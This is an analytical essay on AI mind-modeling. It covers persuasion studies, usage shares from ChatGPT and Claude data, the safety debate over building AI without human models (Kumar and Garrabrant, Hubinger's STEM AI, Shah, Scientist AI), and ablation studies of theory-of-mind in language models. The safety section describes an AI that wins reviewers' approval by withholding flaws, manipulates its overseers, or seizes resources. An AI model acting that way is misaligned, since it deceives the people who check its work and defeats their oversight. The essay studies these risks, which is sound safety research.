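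The distinction between opinions and choices doesn't fully explain when knowing the listener helps. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, and donating is a particular choice. In MindGames, o3 also persuaded 43% of people who had their own preferences, though it rarely asked what those preferences were. Mind-modeling probably matters most when the listener is guarded and an argument that would persuade one person would put off another. Even then, the persuader has to be able to use what it knows, and the informed sellers in the car negotiations mostly failed to do so.

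If this is right, an AI that does not model people might be worse at manipulating a wary individual but could still shift public opinion by supplying many facts.

Settling the question would take an experiment that removes only the model's attention to the listener and keeps the conversation. One group would talk to a model that reads their messages. The other would receive replies that the model had written to a different person with the same initial opinion, matched for length and number of claims. The loss in persuasion, as a share of the full effect, would estimate how much of the effect depends on using what the listener reveals. This would be an overestimate if participants noticed that the replies didn't answer them, so the researchers would also need to test replies that acknowledge each message but don't adapt the argument to it.

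The same experiment could measure both average opinion and a particular choice, such as giving to one named charity out of several. If influencing the choice depends more on mind-modeling, removing attention to the listener should reduce the effect on the choice by a larger share than the effect on average opinion. The last MindGames experiment is also worth repeating with current models and several hundred games in each condition, since its rise from 43% to 94% is the strongest sign so far that knowing a real listener's preferences can make a large difference.

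## What AI is used for, and how much of it involves people's minds

Mind-modeling matters a great deal for some work and very little for other work, so its overall importance depends on how much of each kind AI does. With good enough data, one could calculate it as

overall drop = sum over all kinds of work of (share of work × specific drop)

Researchers have rough estimates of the drop for only a few tasks. They have much better data on the shares, but the shares depend on whether one counts messages, conversations, users, computing or wages.

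### What people ask AI to do

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort ChatGPT messages by topic. They counted messages rather than users, so someone who sends fifty messages about one essay counts fifty times as much as someone who asks a single question. David Deming, a co-author, reports the main shares in his newsletter, forklightning. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to advice, made up 28.3% of messages, writing 28.1% and looking for information 21.3%. Programming made up only 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%.

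OpenAI has since published figures based on a million messages a month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical guidance was the largest category in September 2026, at 28.1% of messages, while writing had fallen to 21.4%. Since July 2024, programming, mathematics and data analysis together had fallen from 13.5% to 4.6%, and images and other media had risen from 2.0% to 8.8%. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reports that people were looking for information in about one message in five.

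OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges that these figures probably understate business and technical use, because they leave out company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Writing and communication is also the most common use in OpenAI's separate data on companies, but almost half of the messages from software and data teams concern coding. Another OpenAI paper, which counts users as well as messages, found that more than half of active users at organizations did some documentation or technical writing in a given week, according to TechInformed.

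Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations with Claude by their main output. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Conversational outputs and written documents each made up about a third of the total, and code and other technical work about a sixth. Yet coding was 35% of use on Claude.ai in February, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. The sorting method probably explains part of the difference, because a conversation about a bug can end in an explanation instead of a program. Usage may also have changed since February, and the June report covers another product as well.

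### Three kinds of work

For the purposes of this question, tasks fall into three kinds:

- **Specified work** needs no model of a person once the request is complete. Solving an equation is an example.
- **Intent work** requires working out what the requester wants, as most programming does.
- **People work** aims to change what somebody knows, believes, feels or decides. It includes teaching, persuading and advising someone on a personal decision.

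Writing for an audience involves people's minds because its purpose is to affect readers. A note declining a wedding invitation, for example, has to keep the couple from feeling snubbed, and a clear, grammatical note can fail at that. The writer might need only general knowledge of what readers like, since personalized political messages barely outperform generic ones. That could reduce how much is lost without knowledge of the particular reader, but it wouldn't change the purpose of the note.

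Editing is closer to intent work, because the user's draft already contains what they want to say and the editor mainly has to preserve it. Some editing is people work, though, such as making an email sound less angry to the person who will read it.

Customer service is mostly intent work. Someone who complains that an order never came may want the goods or a refund, and the job is done when they get whichever they want. Company rules usually determine what the agent can offer. Calming a furious customer or talking one out of canceling a subscription is people work. How customer service is classified has little effect on the shares below, because companies tend to run it through their own software. LeadDev, for example, lists customer support among the things technology companies build on OpenAI's models.

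Practical guidance is harder to classify. Deming distinguishes it from web search because ChatGPT can fit a workout routine to a person's needs and revise the routine when they object. Much of practical guidance is therefore intent work, but advice about health or self-care may also aim to change what someone decides. OpenAI also counts tutoring as practical guidance, and tutoring is people work.

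### Calculating the shares

The table applies these placements to the 2025 ChatGPT study. Some of the narrower categories come from Deming's newsletter, and the mathematics figure comes from eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). The rows for how-to advice, other writing and everything else are each what remains of a larger category after subtracting the others.

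| Category | Share of messages | Main placement | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for information | 21.3% | Specified | Intent |
| Translation | 4.5% | Specified | People |
| Mathematics | 3.0% | Specified | None |
| How-to advice, health and creative ideas | 18.1% | Intent | People |
| Editing or critiquing the user's text | 10.6% | Intent | People |
| Programming | 4.2% | Intent | None |
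| Other writing, such as messages and fiction | 13.0% | People | Intent |
| Tutoring and teaching | 10.2% | People | None |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | People | None |
| Everything else, such as images and small talk | 13.2% | Unplaced | Any |

With the main placements, the shares are

specified work = 21.3 + 4.5 + 3.0 = 28.8%

intent work = 18.1 + 10.6 + 4.2 = 32.9%

people work = 13.0 + 10.2 + 1.9 = 25.1%

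Reclassifying a single category can change these shares considerably. If how-to advice counts as people work, the share of people work rises from 25.1% to 43.2%. If other writing counts as intent work, because much of it has no particular reader, people work falls to 12.1%. If looking for information counts as intent work, because people often phrase their questions vaguely, specified work falls to 7.5%.

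The next table gives the lowest and highest share each kind of work could have if every borderline category moved in the same direction. The last column also adds the unplaced row.

| Kind of work | Lowest | Main | Highest | Highest with unplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | 3.0% | 28.8% | 28.8% | 42.0% |
| Intent | 4.2% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 80.4% |
| People | 12.1% | 25.1% | 58.3% | 71.5% |

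The ranges for intent work and people work are too wide to say which is larger. But specified work is at most 42% of messages, so at least 58% involve either the requester's intent or somebody's mind. Even if every programming request came with a complete specification and so counted as specified work, that minimum would be about 54%.

The same calculation for September 2026 would need the narrower categories. If the mix within practical guidance and within writing has stayed the same, the decline in writing lowers the share of messages that are people work from 25% to about 22%.

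### Counting work messages, conversations or computing

Only 32.2% of ChatGPT requests in September 2026 were work-related, so a count limited to paid work would leave out most of these messages. In the 2025 study, writing made up about 40% of work messages. About two thirds of all writing requests asked for changes to text the user had supplied, according to eDiscovery Today. If that proportion also holds at work, counting only requests for new text as people work would add about 13% of work messages, while counting all writing would add about 40%.

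People seem to use ChatGPT at work more for their own decisions than for influencing others. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that decisions made up 21.6% of work requests in the United States, and that advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. Deming was surprised that making decisions and solving problems was the most common use even among salespeople, ahead of selling or influencing. But these categories may be too broad. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared chat records with a national survey of workers and concluded that classifiers put too many chats into generic activities that many occupations share. For example, a salesperson's question about how to win back a client could count as "solving problems".

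Anthropic's count of conversations gives a similarly wide range for the share of AI use that involves people's minds. The share is 11% if only guidance counts, and about two thirds if every conversational output and written document counts.

None of these sources measures spending. The closest substitute is the number of tokens, the units of text a model processes and produces, because processing more tokens costs more. In Anthropic's data on work conversations, building an app took more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation took about a fifth as many as the median, so an app took at least fifteen times as many tokens as an explanation. Counting tokens instead of conversations would therefore give more weight to intent work such as building software, and less to short explanations, many of which are a kind of teaching.

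Anthropic also had a classifier rate how much each conversation left to Claude's judgment. Mathematics, translation and simple questions scored lowest, while apps, games and presentations scored highest. The ratings also depended on the product. In ordinary chat, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median session that produced a blog post had one human prompt, although the requests were similar. An agent has to infer more of what the user wants when the user has fewer chances to correct it, unless the prompt is very complete. If more work moves to agents, intent work may become harder even if its share stays the same.

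### What the labor market rewards

People give AI the work it already does well, so their requests may understate the value of work it does badly. Another way to weight types of work is by wages and employment, because employers pay for abilities whether or not AI has them.

In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), Deming measured how much social skill each American occupation requires. He averaged four ratings from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations: coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness. Social perceptiveness, which means noticing how others react and understanding why, is close to theory of mind. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US labor force. Jobs requiring a lot of mathematics but less social interaction shrank by 3.3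 points. Employment and wages grew especially strongly in jobs requiring both mathematics and social skill.

Deming also found that people with better social skills had a much larger pay advantage in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s. But he measured individual social skill by things like how outgoing people said they were, and an outgoing person may be poor at working out what others think. *The Rising Return to Noncognitive Skill* (2022), by Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues, found a similar rise in Sweden between 1992 and 2013 in the pay advantage from a mixture of traits that also included persistence and emotional stability.

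Later experiments come closer to measuring theory of mind. In *Team Players* (2021), Weidmann and Deming repeatedly assigned people to random teams and looked for those whose teams did better than the members' individual skills predicted. These people scored higher on a test of recognizing emotions from photographs of eyes, but not on IQ. The researchers estimated social skill from both the test and the effect on teams, and found that it improved team performance about as much as IQ did.

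The evidence on managers is more mixed. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues again used random assignment in *How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (2024) and found that fluid intelligence and skill at economic decisions predicted good management. People who volunteered to manage did worse than those chosen by lottery, partly because they overrated their own social skills.

In Anthropic's data, computing and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude use but 4% of US jobs, while management accounts for 4% of sessions and 7% of jobs. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey, so they do use Claude, but apparently for tasks other than managing. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, some respondents, especially experienced ones, mentioned building trust and managing people.

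Weighting by employment would therefore count programming much less and management more. It would also add a lot of driving, cooking and construction, which current language models cannot do and which mostly fall outside the three kinds of work. Within office work, the share of people work would probably be larger than it is in present AI use, but nobody seems to have calculated it task by task.

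Wages may also overstate how much an AI system would gain from modeling minds. In Deming's economic model, social skills are valuable because they make it easier for workers to divide tasks among themselves. An AI system that does a whole job alone needs to coordinate less with colleagues, but it still has to understand the people it works for.

### Why a category is not a measure of dependence

A label such as "tutoring" does not show whether the model represented anybody's mind. A student may paste in a homework question and want only the answer. The classifier might label a question about whether a mole looks dangerous as a search for information, but the person asking may be frightened, and a good reply would take that into account.

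The overall drop could be small even if people work is a large share of AI use. Removing personalization reduced the persuasive effect by about 5% in the largest political study, and removing adaptive problem selection reduced the exam score by about 10% in the Taipei Python course. If people work made up 25% of messages and all of it had drops of this size, it would contribute only 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points to the overall drop. The true contribution could be much larger, because in both experiments the AI could still respond to what people wrote.

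The number of messages is also a poor guide to value. Business users of OpenAI's products report saving 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to LeadDev, and those in data science, engineering and communications report saving 60 to 80. Those fields include both technical work and writing for an audience, so the figures do not clearly favor either. Data analysis made up 33.7% of scientists' Claude sessions in an Anthropic study, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), but the scientists surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. A single good idea could be worth more than hundreds of routine analyses, which a count of sessions would not show.

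## The case for building AI that does not model people

Some safety researchers would prefer that powerful AI systems not model human minds, even if this made them less useful. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) set out the main arguments in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work, but several of their points also apply to narrower systems.

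Most plans for making AGI safe have it learn what people want from what they say, do or approve of, because nobody knows how to write human values down in full. Kumar and Garrabrant use the term "human model" for what a system learns this way, and also for systems that imitate human thinking. They ask researchers to put more effort into designs that work without human models, but do not ask them to abandon plans that rely on them.

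### The independent audit

Their main argument is about how people check an AI system's work. Suppose a new city wants an AI to design its mass transit system. The developers test the AI on made-up cities, and its designs look sensible and come with supporting evidence. The city must then decide whether to trust the design the AI produces for its real streets.

Kumar and Garrabrant think reviewers' approval of an AI's design is better evidence that the design is good if the AI doesn't model people. If an AI designing a railway knows about trains and passenger numbers but nothing about its reviewers, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it has learned what reviewers approve of, it could also win them over in other ways, such as by not reporting that a station will be dangerously crowded every morning. They compare this to an exam, where a student's score reflects knowledge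 of the material if the student studied the material, but may mostly reflect skill at taking exams if the student studied only past exams.

The effect is easy to calculate. Let g be the share of an AI's designs that are good, a the chance that reviewers approve a good design, and b the chance that they approve a bad one. Then

P(good, given approval) = g × a / [g × a + (1 − g) × b]

In a hypothetical example, two AI designers each produce equal numbers of good and bad designs. The first optimizes for quality and has no information about the reviewers, who approve 90% of its good designs and 20% of its bad ones. Its approved designs are therefore good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. The second optimizes for looks, so reviewers approve 99% of its good designs and 90% of its bad ones. Its approved designs are good with probability 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.45), or 52%, which is barely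 above the 50% the city could have assumed without a review.

But the two designers may not be equally good, since an AI that understands how people travel might design better trains. If 80% of the second designer's work were good, 81% of its approved designs would be good, about the same as for the first. If ignorance of people cut the first designer's share of good designs to 20%, only 53% of its approved designs would be good. So the audit argument shows that approval is weaker evidence when a designer has aimed for it, but it doesn't show which designer the city should use. The example also assumes that the second designer tries to please its reviewers, but an AI could understand them without trying to please them.

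Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that removing human models would not completely solve the problem. If developers reject designs that look bad and keep adjusting the system, they may select for designs that fool them. Repeated attempts raise the risk even without adjustment. In the example, a single design from the first AI has a 10% chance of being bad and still getting approval, but if the city keeps requesting new designs until it approves one, the chance that it builds a bad one rises to 18%. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that optimizes against its own model of the reviewers.

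The argument also matters less when an AI's work can be checked without relying on human judgment. Knowing what mathematicians tend to overlook would not help an AI get a false proof past the proof checker Lean. A transit design can be partly checked in a similar way, by measuring travel time and reliability, but many things people want from AI can't be.

### What could go wrong if the builders make mistakes

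Kumar and Garrabrant also think the builders of the first AGI might make programming errors or misunderstand their own design. They argue that such mistakes would be more dangerous in a system that knows a lot about human preferences.

One danger is badly encoded values. If a system meant for a limited task ends up pursuing a goal without limit, proponents of this approach would prefer that goal to be abstract, like solving puzzles. A goal that refers to people could do worse harm if, for instance, its sign were reversed. OpenAI researchers once made this mistake on a small scale while training the language model GPT-2 on human ratings. They had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores. A bug reversed the reward but left the text fluent, and the model learned to write only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep while the training ran, so they noticed only after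 it had finished.

Another danger is manipulation, because a system with a good psychological model of its overseers could predict which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will miss. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." This is doubtful as a general claim, since software that predicts which crimes the police will solve is not close to being able to commit an unsolvable one. Persuasion research also suggests that keeping a system ignorant of people gives only partial protection, since personalization added little to the effect of political conversations. But fooling a wary overseer is more like the MindGames task, in which OpenAI's o3 did far worse when it could not see what its target knew and wanted.

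A system that accurately represents human values and cares about them could also become a target for threats. Someone might threaten to harm people unless the system hands over money or control. Any system with goals is open to threats, but a threat against a system whose only goal is solving puzzles would be aimed at its puzzles rather than at people.

The last two concerns apply only if modeling people involves simulating something like a person. A detailed enough simulation might be able to suffer, in which case running or deleting it could be wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". Also, because people pursue goals, a part of the system that models them might start to pursue goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this risk only slightly. Neither concern seems to apply to a simple model, such as one that estimates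 how many commuters will take a bus.

### The difficulties they accept

Kumar and Garrabrant list several reasons why avoiding human models would be hard. One is that it's unclear how to get much benefit from a system without human models. Even if an AI could prove any theorem or manufacture objects atom by atom, people would still have to work out how to use it to make the future better.

Tasks are also hard to specify, because explicit goals usually leave out things people care about. This is why researchers want machines to work out what people mean. If AI did not model people, then people or simpler systems would have to turn each vague request into an exact task. This could matter a great deal, since agents in the coding benchmarks that had neither complete requirements nor a client to question failed nearly all of the freelance tasks.

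Even technical tasks reveal something about people. A transit problem includes where they live and when they travel, and a set of puzzles contains clues about who designed it. Avoiding all such information would rule out almost everything except fundamental physics. But a system can have some information about people and still be safer, as long as it has too little to help it deceive or manipulate them.

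Modeling people may be the best way to do many tasks. Some human ways of thinking may be worth copying, and an AI may be unable to copy them without also copying a lot of information about what people want.

### STEM AI

In 2020, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a proposal called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract technical problems and use transparency tools, which inspect what a network is computing, to make sure it was not modeling anything else.

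Hubinger thought an AI that does not model people might be much less able to trick them than one with complex models of their behavior. Preventing it from developing goals might also be easier, since a model that represents agents such as people may be more likely to become an agent itself. It could still be very valuable, because technical advances could cure major diseases or create whole industries.

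He also saw serious weaknesses. A very capable STEM AI might still come into conflict with people, because resources and control are useful for almost any goal. A system that reasons only about technical problems could also design another that reasons about people. And a STEM AI could not help researchers make later AI systems safe, because that work requires reasoning about people, so its discoveries might make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer. He suggested using it to develop technologies that could help with safety, such as simulating a whole human brain on a computer, but was unsure this would work.

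The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant worked when he made these arguments, still favors a restriction of this kind. But MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) warns that training only on scientific papers would not be enough, because papers reveal a lot about the people who wrote them. Defending a method against likely criticism, for example, shows what the writers think their readers believe. MIRI would have a weak AI reduce the papers to bare facts about biology or physics, then train a stronger AI on those facts, leaving out programming and the game theory of conflicts. A system restricted in this way might help develop drugs but could not do the coding work that people now give to AI.

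### Shah's objections and Garrabrant's answers

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who later worked at DeepMind, argued in comments on the 2019 essay that researchers should expect AI to model people and should learn to deal with it. He reasoned that a system needs information to pick out what people want from all the things it could do. Each bit of information halves the options, so choosing one behavior from a million takes about 20 bits. The most useful systems will be those that get the most information about what people want and interpret it correctly. A system with that much information understands people very well, even if nobody gave it an explicit human model, so keeping it ignorant of people would limit how useful it could be.

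This argument is strongest for work whose requirements are hard to write down. A few lines of Lean can contain all the information needed for a mathematical problem, because a person has already worked out what mathematicians want. Shah allowed that tools with formal specifications might be an exception, but expected their usefulness to have a limit.

Shah also doubted that developers could accept the loss of performance and stay competitive, since others would build more useful systems that do model people. He thought countries could coordinate to prevent such systems from being built, or a single developer could get far enough ahead to use its AI to stop everyone else. In the second case, the AI could not consider how society would react, so people would have to devise the plan themselves and use the AI only for narrow technical help. Shah thought this was unlikely to work, though he admitted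 that he was relying mostly on intuition.

In a conversation published in 2021, Shah agreed with Garrabrant that a system that models people is closer to manipulating them, and that it is worth steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. They differed mainly over human oversight.

Shah said that how much a system models people depends mostly on its task, so people could train a physics AI without teaching it much about themselves. Garrabrant answered that this works only if people judge the AI by its results alone. If they also judge how it reasons, as many safety proposals require, their judgments carry a lot of information about them. Shah agreed, and guessed that overseeing a physics AI's reasoning might increase its information about people tenfold, though he said he had made up the number. For a marketing AI, which already needs to know a great deal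 about people, the increase might be 1%.

Developers therefore face a choice between two risks. If people oversee a system's reasoning, it learns about its overseers and may use that knowledge to manipulate them. If they don't, it has to work out for itself how to reason and may do so in ways that nobody understands. Shah preferred the first risk because he was optimistic that overseers could detect manipulation.

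Garrabrant was much less optimistic, and by then this had become his main reason for avoiding human models. He thought that after perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might be able to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system thinking about people was doing so to help or to manipulate them. This was a more precise version of the claim that modeling is close to manipulation. He meant that an observer would find the two hard to tell apart, not that a system doing one was likely to start doing the other.

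Shah mostly accepted that a STEM AI somewhat smarter than people would be safe, because turning on people successfully requires knowing how they will respond. But he thought a far more intelligent one might start studying the outside world to get more resources, and learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant replied that he did not want to rely on such systems forever. He suggested that a STEM AI could, for example, invent technology for scanning human brains, which might later allow a safer way of building AI.

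Garrabrant's case for the approach depends on three claims: that an AI can become very capable at technical work without modeling people, that this would be safer, and that technical work alone could be enough to protect the world from dangerous AI. He thought all three were likely enough to hold together that the approach deserved a lot of attention, especially since few people were working on it. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about each claim. He cited DeepMind's AlphaFold as proof that narrow technical success was possible, but expected general reasoning to be much easier to learn from people. He thought plans that rely on human oversight were many times more likely to succeed.

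### Keeping the knowledge and removing the goals

Another approach is to let an AI model people but try to prevent it from having goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that develops theories to explain its observations and uses them to estimate how likely different answers are. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, describe how LawZero, an organization working on safe AI, is trying to build it. They want its theories to cover everything "from the motion of particles to human and AI behavior".

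They plan to label the training text with its sources, so that the system learns that somebody wrote "the Earth is flat" without learning it as a fact. They would also never train the system on the effects of its predictions, so training should not favor answers that lead people to do particular things, such as approve its work. If this works, it would address much of the audit argument, because the system would model its reviewers without optimizing for their approval.

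Fornasiere and colleagues hope to use the system to check the actions of other AI agents, for example by asking it whether an action would harm people. A system that knew nothing about people would struggle to answer. They acknowledge that a user could misuse the system's knowledge of people, and suggest that it may be enough to block questions about how agents behave and restrict users to factual questions. The work is still in progress, and they say that getting accurate answers to some of the hypothetical questions used in training is an open problem.

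### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Researchers could test the audit argument by training two AI designers on a task where the true quality of a design is measurable but hidden from reviewers. They could give only one designer records of what reviewers had approved, then compare how often each designer's approved designs were good. A third designer could have the records but no reward for approval, to show whether the problem comes from knowing about the reviewers or from trying to please them.

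How much usefulness AI would lose by not modeling people is also an empirical question. In the rough count of ChatGPT messages, specified work makes up at most 42%, which supports Shah's view that avoiding human models would rule out much of what people want from AI. But Hubinger and Garrabrant were thinking of a few extremely valuable technical results, and we can learn little about those from a count of messages. There is also no good evidence on whether a system could achieve them without first learning from people, because the language models behind the mathematics of autumn 2026 had all learned from people first.

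Some disagreements are about values or strategy. No experiment on AI performance could show whether a simulated person has moral status, or how much usefulness is worth giving up to make the worst outcomes less likely. Judging whether governments would enforce a ban on more useful systems requires a political forecast.

Garrabrant hopes to distinguish an AI's thoughts about physics from its thoughts about people, but this depends on better tools for looking inside networks. Early results are discouraging. The method that Jamaa and colleagues tested probably did not find the units that represent mental states, so developers could not rely on a tool like this to confirm that a STEM AI was not modeling people.

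## Switching off mind-modeling inside a trained model

To switch off mind-modeling in a trained model, developers would first have to find where it happens. Researchers can read some beliefs from a network's internal activity and change them. But disabling the parts involved often damages other abilities, and most attempts remove only a little of the mind-modeling.

### Finding beliefs and user models

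As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from these numbers. To look for beliefs, researchers run false-belief stories through the model, record the activations and label each story with what the character believes. If a probe trained on this data can identify beliefs in new stories, the activations must contain information about those beliefs.

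Zhu and colleagues did this in 2024 with two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that their probes could identify both what the character believed and what was true, even on tasks the probes had not been trained on.

A network can contain information it never uses, though. Researchers check for this by steering, which means changing the activations in the direction the probe found and seeing whether the model's answers change. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports that Zhu and colleagues could steer beliefs as well as read them.

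In the same year, Yida Chen and colleagues applied both methods to the person using a chatbot. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, they read the user's likely age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of an open-weight model. They built a dashboard that displayed these estimates and let people change them, which altered the chatbot's behavior. Erasing these attributes would remove some personalization, but a model could still work out what a user wants without knowing the user's age.

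### Separating belief from fact

Steele and colleagues looked for where a model separates beliefs from facts. Their models read, for example, that a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue. The models then completed a sentence about what Anna thinks or about the cup's real color.

The researchers searched for small parts of a model's activations that changed its answer when copied from one story into another. One part held the color. Copying it from a story where Anna believes the cup is red into one where she believes it is blue made the model answer that she thinks it is red. But the same part controlled answers about the real color almost as strongly, so it did not mark the color as a belief. Another part, active when the model reached the question, determined whether the model answered with the color Anna believed the cup to be or its real color. The researchers found this arrangement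 in three families of models.

Erasing the part that holds the color would therefore remove facts along with beliefs. The part that chooses between them looks like a better target, but a companion paper reports that models use the same arrangement for counterfactual, fictional and past situations. Disabling that part might stop a model from working out what would happen if a server failed, a question a programmer could easily ask. The experiments also used very simple sentences and didn't test whether the models could predict what Anna would do.

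*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) studies nested beliefs, such as what John thinks Mary believes, by copying activations between runs of two newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. It separates questions that require nesting from those with a shortcut. If John is right about what Mary believes, for example, a model can answer a question about John's view by giving Mary's actual belief. An ablation that removed only the ability to nest beliefs would not affect those answers, so a test full of such questions could miss the loss.

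*Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that does this kind of research itself. In the small Pythia models, the system found "belief heads", attention heads (parts that carry information between words) that matter for answering questions about beliefs. Masking some of them did more damage the longer a model had been trained, so the heads seem to develop along with the ability to answer these questions.

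### Disabling units that respond to belief stories

Removing a model's general ability to attribute beliefs is harder than locating a belief in one sentence. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to remove this ability from 20 models by disabling the units that best distinguished stories about minds from control stories. They used four sets of stories from brain-imaging studies, about false beliefs and desires, irony and deceit, economic games, and moral intent. GPT-5 wrote 100 new stories of each type, including controls, so that the models could not have seen them in training. The researchers measured each unit's activation just before the model had to answer. They then ran each model on 19 to 24 tests on which it normally scored above chance, once with the selected units disabled and once with an equal number of control units disabled.

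The tests covered theory of mind and implied meaning, such as irony and hints. Scores fell by 0.30 for implied meaning and 0.25 for theory of mind, on the scale of the researchers' regression. These drops exceeded those from the control removal by only 0.07 and 0.06, respectively.

This type of regression normally uses log-odds, which allows a rough estimate of the specific drop. A model that starts with 70% right answers would fall to about 66% after the control removal and about 64.5% after the targeted one. The specific drop would be (66 − 64.5) / 70, or about 2% of the starting accuracy.

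Results varied widely around the average, depending on the set of stories. The researchers selected units eight times, using different stories and statistical rules. The table shows four of these selections and the average, with specific drops calculated for the same hypothetical model.

| Stories used to select units | Theory-of-mind loss | Loss beyond control | General language loss | Specific drop |
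|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic games | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 16% |
| False beliefs and desires | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 9% |
| Irony and deceit | 0.14 | −0.05 | 0.03 | −2% |
| Moral intent | 0.19 | −0.11 | 0.08 | −4% |
| Average of all eight | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 2% |

The economic games may have worked best because their controls were the most closely matched. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes her offer to 1 euro and Ben rejects it. One version is followed by a question about what Ben believes about the offer, and the control is the same story followed by a question about how much money he will have. A unit that responds differently to the two versions can't just be reacting to the subject of the story.

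But these units were also the only selection whose removal clearly lowered general language scores. Across all eight selections, the 95% interval for the language loss runs from −0.10 to 0.35, so it includes both no loss and a loss larger than the one on theory of mind. The language scores also came from only two datasets, one on grammar and one on whether one sentence follows from another. The evidence that the ablations spared language is therefore weak.

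Scores often fell most on entity tracking, which the researchers tested in 13 of the models. In that test, a model reads what is in each of several boxes and has to say what one of them contains. Scores on analogies fell less, so the ablation did not damage all reasoning equally. Coding also requires entity tracking, for instance to follow which value a variable holds. An ablation like this could therefore lower coding scores even if coding required no mind-modeling.

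### Changing a few sensitive parameters

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, changed a network's parameters, the stored numbers it learns in training, instead of its activations. They estimated how much each parameter matters for false-belief tasks and their true-belief controls:

sensitivity = average over examples of (change in error per small change in the parameter)²

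The researchers took the most sensitive parameters, excluding those that also mattered most for predicting ordinary text, and set them to the average value of the parameters around them. Changing as little as 0.001% of the parameters, about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, considerably lowered theory-of-mind scores.

The table shows results for eight of the 15 models on Kosinski's type of false-belief task. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

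| Model | Theory of mind before | After | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 61.7% | 49.0% | 6.14 | 7.46 |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.9% | 47.9% | 7.22 | 8.37 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 51.7% | 39.6% | 9.77 | 10.46 |
| Qwen2-7B | 64.7% | 47.8% | 7.14 | 7.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9% | 43.4% | 6.85 | 8.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.3% | 38.1% | 7.46 | 8.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.0% | 48.8% | 13.15 | 14.53 |
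| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.8% | 63.4% | 7.77 | 7.67 |

By our calculation, the average theory-of-mind score for all the models except Jamba fell from 57.2% to 45.6%, a relative loss of about 20%. Changing the same number of random parameters had almost no effect, so subtracting this lenient control still leaves a loss of about 20%. That estimate is probably too high, because the researchers tried about 25 amounts of change for each model and reported the one that lowered theory-of-mind scores most.

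The scores for separate tasks suggest that much of the loss had little to do with modeling minds. In the true-belief versions, the character knows the facts, so a model can answer from what is true. By our averages over the same 14 models, scores fell by about a fifth on both versions, from 41% to 32% on false-belief and from 63% to 50% on true-belief. An ablation specific to representing false beliefs should have lowered the false-belief scores much more than the true-belief ones.

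Wu and colleagues found that the models got worse at other tasks too. Most scored lower on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Business ethics scores were among those that fell most, while high school mathematics scores fell less or even rose. The models also became worse at repeating a text word for word, especially a longer one, although this requires no idea of what anyone thinks.

The researchers trace the damage to how a model keeps track of word order. All the models except Jamba use rotary position embedding, which rotates pairs of numbers by an angle that depends on a word's position. The distance between two words then affects how much one influences the other. The sensitive parameters affect the numbers that carry much of this information about distance. Changing these parameters also redirected some of the attention that a network normally gives to the start of a text. When one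 model processed lines from *The Waste Land*, some of its attention shifted from words like "the" and "of" to commas.

A model's answers about a false-belief story are sensitive to this kind of damage because they can depend on whether Sally left before or after Anne moved the marble. But order also matters for the events in a bug report and the lines of a program. These parameters seem to help a model use its context in general, so disabling them would be a poor way to find out which work depends on mind-modeling.

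### Training an ability away

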